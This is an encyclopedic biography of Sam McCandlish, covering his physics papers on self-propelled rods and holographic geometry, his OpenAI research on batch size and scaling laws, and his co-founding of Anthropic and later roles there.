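# Sam McCandlish: from theoretical physics to OpenAI and Anthropic

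## Education and physics research before 2018

Sam McCandlish is a theoretical physicist and machine-learning researcher who co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He received a doctorate in physics from Stanford University in 2017 and held a postdoctoral post at Boston University. In 2018 he joined OpenAI, the laboratory that makes ChatGPT, to work on how the training of AI systems scales. In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, where he served as chief technology officer and, from 2023 to October 2024, as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's safety policy. In October 2025 he became chief architect, and Anthropic announced that he would continue to lead the first stage of model training in that role. He still held the title in November 2026, according to an article on the founders' education in the Vietnamese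 newspaper VnExpress, *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026).

Describing McCandlish's later work requires a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and training is the process that sets them. The *loss* measures how badly the network predicts, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower it. *Compute* is the total amount of arithmetic spent on training. For a language model, the first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually follows. *Reinforcement learning* trains by reward instead of by examples to imitate. The model attempts a task, such as a game or a mathematics problem, and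 training strengthens the behavior that led to a good outcome.

### Brandeis, Stanford and Boston University

McCandlish earned a B.S. in physics and mathematics and an M.S. in physics at Brandeis University in Massachusetts. A graduate fellowship from the US Department of Energy then supported his doctoral work. Just before he enrolled at Stanford, he described his interests in a 2012 profile, *Samuel Russel McCandlish*, on the site of the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). He wanted to understand "the basic physical laws governing the universe" and the properties that emerge from them. He listed elementary particles and fields, string theory, gravity and inflationary cosmology, the study of a very rapid expansion in the early universe. He was also interested in dualities between gravity and other theories, and in using them to explain how electrons behave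 in solids.

The profile also mentions earlier projects, all from before McCandlish started a doctorate. He had worked on a reformulation of quantum field theory in terms of particle paths, on the early universe, and on active matter, which is made up of particles that propel themselves. He had also spent a summer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics studying gravitational microlensing, the brightening of a distant star when a nearer mass bends its light.

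McCandlish's adviser at Stanford was Eva Silverstein, a string theorist and cosmologist. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Samuel Russel McCandlish* gives the thesis title as "Depth Perception in Holography" and the year as 2017. The postdoctoral fellowship is less well documented. The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, an undated third-party profile, places it at Boston University within the Simons Bootstrap Collaboration. VnExpress confirms the university but does not mention the collaboration. Bootstrap physicists try to pin down quantum theories from general requirements, such as symmetry and the rule that probabilities add up to one, without solving the equations of any particular model. The fellowship must have lasted less than two years, because McCandlish received the doctorate in 2017 and moved to OpenAI in 2018.

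### Why moving and passive rods separate

The active-matter project led to a 2011 paper with two Brandeis physicists, Aparna Baskaran and Michael Hagan. Colonies of swimming bacteria usually contain many members that cannot swim, and biologists had observed the two kinds separating in biofilms. Chemical signals between the bacteria might explain this, but *Spontaneous Segregation of Self-Propelled Particles with Different Motilities* examined whether motion and collisions alone could cause it.

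They simulated 6,400 rods with rounded ends on a flat surface. Some rods were active, meaning that a constant force pushed them along their own axis, and the rest were passive. All of them jiggled at random, as small particles in a fluid do. The rods affected one another only by being unable to overlap, so the model had no attraction, signaling or currents in the surrounding fluid. The physicists varied the rods' length (4, 10 or 21 times their width), the share of the surface the rods covered, the fraction of active rods, and the Péclet number (Pe), which compares the strength of propulsion with that of the random jiggling.

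With weak propulsion and few rods, the mixture stayed uniform. As either increased, the active rods gathered into clusters that moved through a thin gas of passive ones. With further increases, the clusters pushed the passive rods into dense groups and left nearly empty wakes behind them. When packed densely, the longest rods first sorted into separate lanes. In most runs, a small group of active rods eventually began to move crosswise and broke the lanes into giant clusters.

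The explanation starts from the fact that active rods collide more often than passive ones. Suppose that passive rods happen to bunch up slightly in one place. Collisions then drive active rods away from it, and a bunch of active rods likewise drives passive rods away. Ordinary diffusion works against this by spreading each kind out again. The even mixture becomes unstable when the mutual pushing outweighs the spreading. Propulsion strengthens the spreading of the active rods by a factor of about 1 + Pe², but it strengthens the push in both directions by that same factor, so at high propulsion the pushing wins. McCandlish and colleagues estimated that the rods separate when

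(1 + Pe²) ρₐ ρₚ L⁴ ≳ 1,

where ρₐ and ρₚ are the densities of active and passive rods and L is the ratio of length to width. The estimate drops numerical factors that may not be close to one, and it fails once clusters form, so it cannot locate the threshold exactly. It does predict that stronger propulsion, denser packing and longer rods all favor separation, and the simulations agreed wherever the estimate applies.

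Clustering then amplifies the separation. When two active rods collide, they tend to line up and travel together, as if attracted to each other. This happens less when an active rod collides with a passive one. Separation concentrates the active rods, so they meet more often and form larger clusters. At moderate densities, adding passive rods to a fixed number of active ones made the clusters bigger. In very crowded systems it made them smaller, because the passive rods got in the way. Colliding clusters also partly remixed the system by trapping the passive rods they had been pushing ahead of them.

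The physicists measured separation with an index that sociologists use for residential segregation. They divided the surface into boxes and compared the fraction of active rods in each box with the overall fraction. If half of all rods are active, the index is 0 when every box is an even mixture and 1 when every box holds only one kind. Because boxes differ somewhat by chance, the physicists subtracted the index for an otherwise identical system without propulsion, which lowered the practical maximum to about 0.75. Long rods separated almost completely at strong propulsion and high density. Separation was greatest when about half of the rods were active.

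A second measurement tracked how much the number of rods in a region varies over time. In an ordinary system at rest, the typical fluctuation grows as the average number of rods raised to the power 0.5. For the active rods, the exponent rose gradually with propulsion and density and leveled off near 0.9, above the 0.75 to 0.8 found in earlier work. The passive rods reached similar values, though only at higher activity, so the active rods' motion had passed to them. The fit covers regions with an average of 1 to 100 rods, because the limited size of the simulation suppresses fluctuations in larger ones.

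The result shows that separation needs neither chemistry nor communication. The model is two-dimensional and leaves out fluid flow, so it does not establish whether real biofilms separate for this reason. The paper suggests testing this by mixing swimming bacteria with a strain whose swimming has been disabled genetically. McCandlish is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which usually indicates the largest share of the work.

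### Measuring a space from its boundary

The Stanford papers are about holography, the proposal that a theory of gravity in a space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. In the best-studied version, AdS/CFT, the space is anti-de Sitter space (AdS), which has negative curvature, and the boundary theory is a conformal field theory (CFT), which looks the same at every scale. McCandlish worked on the case with two dimensions of space, where the interior at any one moment is a disc with hyperbolic geometry and the quantum theory is defined on the circle around it.

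Entanglement entropy connects the two descriptions. It measures how strongly one part of a quantum system is correlated with the rest. In 2006, Shinsei Ryu and Tadashi Takayanagi proposed that the entropy of an interval on the boundary equals the length of the shortest path through the interior between the interval's endpoints, divided by 4G, where G is Newton's constant. Such a path is a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line in a curved space. Boundary entropies therefore give the lengths of geodesics directly. In *Integral Geometry and Holography* (2015), Czech, Lamprou, McCandlish and James Sully used these entropies to find the length of any curve in the interior, including a small loop far from the boundary.

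The method is to count the geodesics that cross the curve, much as a medical scanner reconstructs the inside of a body from many lines through it. It is based on the Crofton formula, a classical theorem. On a flat plane, each line has a direction θ and a signed distance p from the origin. The length of a curve is one quarter of the integral, over all θ and p, of the number of times each line crosses it. For a circle of radius R centered on the origin, every line with p between −R and R crosses twice, so the formula gives ¼ × 2π × 2R × 2 = 2πR, the circumference.

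In a curved interior, the geodesics need to be weighted, and the weights can be calculated from the entropies. If S(u, v) is the entropy of the boundary interval from u to v, the density of geodesics with endpoints near u and v is ∂²S/∂u∂v. The curve's length in units of 4G is one quarter of the integral of this density over all geodesics, with each geodesic counted once for every time it crosses the curve.

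This density also has a meaning in information theory. For three neighboring intervals A, B and C, the conditional mutual information is

I(A, C | B) = S(AB) + S(BC) − S(B) − S(ABC).

The conditional mutual information I(A, C | B) measures the correlation between A and C that remains once B is taken into account. Strong subadditivity, a theorem on quantum entropy, guarantees that it is never negative. The second derivative of S could not serve as a density without this guarantee. Czech and colleagues showed that when A and C are tiny intervals at the two ends of B, the conditional mutual information is exactly the density of geodesics times the sizes of A and C. For larger intervals the contributions add up, so I(A, C | B) is the total weight of the geodesics that run from A to C.

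Take a boundary that is a straight line, which is a good approximation for intervals much shorter than the whole circle. The entropy of an interval is (c/3) ln(length / cutoff). Here c, the central charge, roughly counts the degrees of freedom of the theory, and the cutoff is the smallest distance that the calculation resolves. Differentiating once in u and once in v gives a density of (c/3)/(v − u)². Now let A, B and C be the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. AB and BC have length 2, B has length 1 and ABC has length 3, so the entropies give

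I(A, C | B) = (c/3)(ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 1 − ln 3) = (c/3) ln(4/3).

The cutoff cancels. For the count of geodesics, u runs over A and v over C:

∫₀¹ du ∫₂³ dv (c/3)/(v − u)² = (c/3) ∫₀¹ [1/(2 − u) − 1/(3 − u)] du = (c/3) ln(4/3).

The two routes agree, at about 0.096c.

The set of all geodesics forms a space that the paper calls kinematic space. Each point in this space corresponds to one geodesic and to one interval on the boundary. The space has a geometry like that of spacetime, with each interval lying in the future of every smaller interval it contains. A point in the original interior appears in kinematic space as a curve made up of all the geodesics that pass through the point. The distance between two interior points can be calculated from the volume between their curves. Lengths, points and angles can all be determined in this way from entropies alone.

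The reconstruction applies to a moment of time symmetry in a space with two spatial dimensions. It assumes the Ryu-Takayanagi rule without quantum corrections, and it requires that geodesics from the boundary reach every interior point from every direction. An earlier result, the differential entropy formula, already gave the lengths of closed curves, and Czech and colleagues use it to prove that their density of geodesics yields the correct length. They added the link to integral geometry, which the mathematician Michael Freedman had brought to their attention, and the reading of the density as conditional mutual information. The four names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in the field, so the paper does not show who contributed what.

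Other physicists took up the idea. *Boundary Kinematic Space* (2017) builds on the 2015 paper, and *The thread embodiment of holographic quantum entanglement* (2025) devotes an appendix to the method. McCandlish and his three coauthors on the 2015 paper wrote two follow-ups. The first was about MERA, a tensor network that approximates a quantum state by linking many small arrays of numbers, arranged by scale. They argued that MERA is a discrete version of kinematic space, rather than of the interior itself, as others had suggested. In the second, *Modular Berry Connection for Entangled Subregions in AdS/CFT*, they worked out how to compare the quantum descriptions of neighboring boundary intervals, and showed that in certain cases the mismatch that builds up around a closed sequence of intervals equals the length of a curve in the interior. *Physical Review Letters* published it in 2018,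 the year McCandlish joined OpenAI.

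## The move to OpenAI and the research on how training scales

McCandlish's first paper at OpenAI, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, appeared in December 2018. According to a footnote, he did the work as an OpenAI Fellow, in a paid six-month apprenticeship for people without a formal background in AI research. He wrote the paper with Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, a senior researcher there. Both later co-founded Anthropic with him. The team behind OpenAI's agents for the strategy game Dota 2 contributed measurements. OpenAI also published a post on the results, *How AI Training Scales*, and Wikipedia's *Draft:Sam McCandlish* lists him among its authors. His papers from this period give his affiliation as OpenAI without naming a team, so the contribution notes are the best guide to what he led.

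### How large a batch is worth using

The 2018 paper is about how many machines can usefully share one training run. The machines usually divide the work by splitting each batch, the set of examples that the network processes before its parameters are updated. Each machine calculates a gradient from its share of the examples, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The machines then average their gradients and make one shared update. Adding machines this way speeds up training only as long as larger batches do. By 2018, researchers had trained image classifiers with batches of up to 64,000 images, and the Dota agents used batches of more than a million game steps. Researchers had found these limits by trial and error and could not explain why they differed so much.

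The explanation is statistical. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the data. In a small batch, the quirks of individual examples dominate the estimate, so doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful. In a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, and doubling the batch mostly wastes computation. The *gradient noise scale* predicts where the change happens. Its simple form is

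B = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here G is the true gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, and |G|² is the sum of the squares of those numbers. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients that single examples produce. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the components, so it measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. For a batch of b examples, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is B/b times |G|², so when the batch size equals the noise scale B, the expected squared error equals |G|².

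McCandlish and colleagues derived this by working out how far a single update can lower the loss. Near the current parameters, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function whose curvature is a matrix H. If an update moves the parameters against the estimated gradient with step size ε, the expected loss afterwards is

L − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/b).

The noise enters only through the last term, which penalizes long steps and shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by 1/(1 + B′/b) times as much as it would with a noiseless gradient, where B′ = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG) is the full noise scale. A batch of size B′ therefore gets half of the possible improvement. If the loss curves equally in all directions, H cancels and B′ becomes B. Real losses do not curve equally, but B takes much less computation to measure and in practice usually differs from B′ only by a small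 factor.

Over a whole training run, the theory gives a trade-off between time and cost:

(S/Sₘᵢₙ − 1)(E/Eₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1.

S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples. Sₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of updates, which requires enormous batches, and Eₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of examples, which requires tiny ones. The number of updates largely determines how long training takes, and the number of examples determines how much computation it uses. The *critical batch size* is K = Eₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. Because E = bS, the trade-off can also be written as

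S = Sₘᵢₙ(1 + K/b) and E = Eₘᵢₙ(1 + b/K).

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At a tenth of that size, it needs 11 times the minimum number of updates but only 10% more than the minimum number of examples. At ten times the critical size, the two figures are reversed, so training at close to the maximum speed takes far more data.

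The researchers tested the theory on eight tasks: classifying images from four datasets, generating images, modeling language, and playing Atari games and Dota. They trained at many batch sizes, tuned the step size separately for each, and found the critical batch size by fitting the trade-off curve. They then compared it with the noise scale measured during a single run. The critical batch size ranged from about 20, for a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the five-against-five version of Dota. The noise scale predicted it to within roughly a factor of ten. The Dota result is weaker than the others because a full set of runs would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers used the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound.

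The noise scale also grew during training. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, it rose from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main phase. Language models of different sizes had about the same noise scale when they had the same loss. The predictions were worst for the image generators, where the noise scale was well below the critical batch size, and for handwritten digits, where it was well above. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation. For instance, they considered only one update at a time and assumed that every step has the ideal size.

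OpenAI used the noise scale to choose the batch size for GPT-3, but later researchers have preferred to measure the critical batch size directly. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), William Merrill and colleagues argued that gradient noise is a reliable proxy for the critical batch size only under strong assumptions. They continued training a partly trained model with several batch sizes and looked for the largest one that did not harm the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off, in much the same way for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and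 hardly at all with model size. This agrees with the 2018 finding that model size has little effect of its own.

### The 2020 scaling laws

McCandlish next studied how a model's performance depends on the resources used to train it. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The models ranged from just 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The paper marks Kaplan and McCandlish as equal contributors and credits them with leading the research.

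The loss on new text followed *scaling laws*, simple formulas that relate the loss to the model's size, the amount of training data or the compute used. Each formula applies when the other two resources are plentiful. Compute is measured in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

| Limiting resource | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
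| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The last column follows from the exponents. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The gains are small but very regular, and the trends for size and compute held over at least six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. A laboratory could therefore train a series of small models and use them to estimate how well a much larger one would perform. The constants in the formulas depend on how the text is divided into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also noted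 that the trends must eventually flatten, since the loss cannot reach zero.

The paper also covered how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a larger model leaves less compute for data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens. Larger models learn more from each token, so it was better to train a very large model and stop long before its loss leveled off. This result drew on the work on batch size. The critical batch size grows with compute, so almost all of the extra data can go into larger batches, and the number of updates, and therefore the training time, hardly needs to increase.

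OpenAI put these ideas into practice a few months later with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. The contribution section of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would continue to improve, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about the size of the model and its data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also connects the 0.73 exponent to the development of models as large as GPT-3.

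McCandlish worked on two follow-up scaling papers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), on which he is the last author, extended the laws to images, video, combinations of images and text, and mathematics problems. In each case the loss followed a power law plus a constant, which represents the part of the data that no model can predict. *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, published in February 2021 after he had left OpenAI, measured how much pretraining on text helps a model that then learns to write code. Danny Hernandez, McCandlish and two colleagues expressed the benefit as the amount of additional code that a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss.

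### The correction to the compute split

The advice to put most new compute into model size turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but it did better on a wide range of tests.

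Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the step size during training. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used one schedule of 250,000 updates, in which the step size fell gradually to zero. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, so short training looks worse than it is. Kaplan and colleagues had checked different schedules, but they compared results at the end of training, where the choice made little difference.

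Later work points to other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then removed the difference step by step. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, shortened the warmup, during which the step size rises from zero, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size. The warmup in the 2020 study lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the standard batch size, which is long for a very small model. They did not need to match the decay of the step size to the length of the run to remove the difference. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed most of the gap to leaving out the embeddings. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model but a negligible share of a large one, so omitting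 them distorts the trend at the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues studied. These accounts differ on the details, but all of them trace the error to how the experiments were set up. The finding that loss falls smoothly with scale still held, as did the method of forecasting large runs from small ones.

### Loss and compute in 2026

Pretraining loss became a subject of policy debate in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the Dota team in 2018, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers use loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o,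 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token. The drop from 0.904 to 0.761 therefore means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under the 2020 laws, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drops get slightly smaller. The acceleration therefore means that either compute grew much faster than before or OpenAI improved its methods.

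A fairly ordinary explanation combines the two. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. The flat stretch before 2026 supports this view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also relayed a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

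OpenAI's models improved greatly during the same flat stretch in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting the strength of a pretrained model but a flawed basis for a limit on AI development. As 机器之心 reports, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

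On December 4, 2026, McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect. In a discussion of the post under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish had said only "most".

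This is compatible with the 2020 laws, which describe the effect of scaling up one fixed recipe. A better recipe gives a lower loss for the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated this effect by combining public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's figure, and they scored the models on fairly easy benchmark questions because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data.

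## Co-founding Anthropic and leading its model training

Around the end of 2020, McCandlish and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in January 2021 they founded Anthropic. Most accounts name seven founders. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive. His sister Daniela, formerly vice president of safety and policy, became president. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws, and Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Christopher Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks, and Jack Clark, a former journalist, had worked on policy.

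The business research site Contrary Research adds an eighth founder, Benjamin Mann, who also came from OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 stock prospectus that people often call Mann a co-founder. However, Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Mann does not belong to the holding company through which the other seven vote.

### Why the group left OpenAI

The founders discussed their reasons in *Building Anthropic*, a video that Anthropic released in December 2024. Some of them had known one another for more than a decade, but the group began working closely together at OpenAI, on GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. Kaplan recalled helping to recruit McCandlish. The scaling research was part of the work of the safety team that Dario Amodei had started there. The team believed that people would take safety more seriously if researchers could forecast how AI would develop.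 It also wanted larger models because the early language models were too weak for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

By 2020, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had convinced the group that they needed to act together soon if they wanted any influence over how AI developed. One founder said that "none of us wanted to found a company" and that they had done so out of duty. Another had been reluctant to leave, doubted that the world would benefit from more AI laboratories, and argued for a nonprofit that would do only safety research. They eventually chose a company for practical reasons, since work on the most advanced models takes a great deal of capital, which a company can raise more easily.

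A serious objection to founding another laboratory is that a new competitor can push the others to move faster. The founders respond with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds commercially while taking safety seriously gives its competitors a reason to copy its safety practices. This requires the company to stay close to the front of the field, and therefore to build powerful models.

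OpenAI described the departure as friendly, writing in a December 2020 organizational update that Dario Amodei and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. Press accounts have described more of a conflict. Matuschak's collection of notes, *Anthropic AI*, quotes a 2021 report that traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) attributes Dario Amodei's departure to disagreements about how to develop AI safely.

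In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed selling AI products, and noted that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision elsewhere than to argue with someone else's. Daniela Amodei described the move in similar terms in a talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), as "running towards something versus running away from something".

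The accounts therefore conflict over the Microsoft investment but are compatible on the main point, a disagreement about how to develop AI responsibly. They describe the group as a whole, so McCandlish's own reasons may have differed. The emphasis on research lasted about two years. According to *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026), the founders did not release Claude to the public because they feared starting an AI race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first.

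### Training the early models

Anthropic's papers from 2021 and 2022 often have dozens of authors, so it is hard to tell from an author list what each person did. The most informative contribution note is in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which has 51 authors. The paper credits McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph with leading the pretraining of the models, and McCandlish and Dario Amodei with leading the development of the reinforcement learning infrastructure. Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the core of that infrastructure.

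*Constitutional AI* describes a way to make a model less harmful without having people label harmful answers. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model answered provocative requests, then criticized and rewrote its answers according to a principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fit a principle. The researchers used these choices to train another model to score answers, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the founders' video, one speaker recalled that the early versions were quite complicated. The team simplified the method by relying on language models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions well. The resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it explained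 its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used the methods of the scaling research to study how to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. McCandlish and his 21 co-authors compared three ways of teaching a model what a good answer is: imitating good examples, telling good examples from bad ones, and ranking answers by quality. They tested each on models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Ranking worked much better than imitation when answers varied by degree, and its advantage often grew with model size. When an answer was simply right or wrong, as with a program that passes or fails its tests, learning to tell good from bad did about as well as imitation.

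*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) lists McCandlish last of its 18 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. The paper studies the effect of repeated text in pretraining data, which occurs because web text contains duplicates and developers sometimes repeat high-quality text on purpose. The researchers trained models on data that was mostly unique but included a small portion that appeared many times. In one case, they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training text. This lowered the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to that of a model half its size, even though the other 90% of the text was unique.

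The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. With few repetitions, the model cannot memorize the repeated text, and with very many, the repeated portion is so small that memorizing it takes little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorize the text, but doing so uses much of its capacity. Repetition especially harmed the model's ability to copy from earlier in a text. This ability depends on *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The finding connects a change in the loss to a change in a specific mechanism inside the model.

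*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is further from McCandlish's main work, and he is one of 16 authors. It addresses why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. The researchers trained very small networks to compress a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ expands them, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and only two dimensions, the network stored just two features, without interference, when all features were usually active. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored all five by pointing them toward the corners of a regular pentagon.

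The features interfere because five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. In the pentagon, a feature's two nearest neighbors are 72 degrees away and overlap with it by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other two are 144 degrees away, with an overlap of about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative interference, and a negative offset can suppress much of the positive interference. The remaining interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. If each is active independently 10% of the time, any given pair is active together only 1% of the time. The researchers called this kind of storage *superposition*. Their networks were artificial, but the result showed precisely how a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons.

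### From chief technology officer to chief architect

McCandlish was chief technology officer (CTO) by October 2024, when Anthropic referred to him by that title in announcing his successor as Responsible Scaling Officer. Rahul Patil replaced him as CTO in October 2025. Patil had been CTO of the payments company Stripe and, before that, an engineering executive at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic, which had more than 300,000 business customers by then, presented the appointment as a way to meet growing demand from companies.

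McCandlish moved to the new post of chief architect. Anthropic wrote that he would continue to lead pretraining, so he had already led it as CTO. He may not have personally run everything that Patil took over, because a new executive's duties can differ from the predecessor's. The announcement divided the work as follows:

| Area | Executive | What the work generally involves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | McCandlish | Choosing a model's design, size and data, and running the first stage of training |
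| RL infrastructure | McCandlish | Building the systems on which models learn by reward |
| Research productivity | McCandlish | Making experiments faster to set up, run and compare |
| Product | Patil | Building the applications and services that customers use |
| Compute | Patil | Obtaining chips and dividing them among teams |
| Infrastructure | Patil | Maintaining the computer systems that other teams rely on |
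| Inference | Patil | Running finished models to answer users' requests |
| Data science | Patil | Analyzing how people use the products |
| Security | Patil | Protecting the models and customers' data |

Pretraining a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so a developer cannot try many versions at full size. Researchers test changes to the design, data and training settings on small models, and use scaling laws to predict which changes will still help in a large one. Once the full run starts, they watch the loss for sudden jumps and look for faulty chips and errors in the data. If a prediction was wrong, the company may not find out until it has used much of the compute. Research productivity therefore matters, because researchers who complete small experiments faster can rule out more options before the large run.

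Reinforcement learning needs different systems because the model generates its own training data. If the model is learning to program, for example, one group of machines runs it to generate many attempts at each problem, another runs the resulting programs to check whether they work, and a third uses the results to update the parameters. The updated model then has to go back to the first group. Some attempts take far longer than others, so machines that finish early may have to wait for the rest. Engineers can reduce the waiting by letting machines start new attempts before the update is finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

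McCandlish had already led the development of such infrastructure in 2022, so the 2025 change partly returned him to earlier work. By 2025, reinforcement learning had become one of the main ways to improve models. The new post made him responsible for both pretraining and the systems for the training that follows it.

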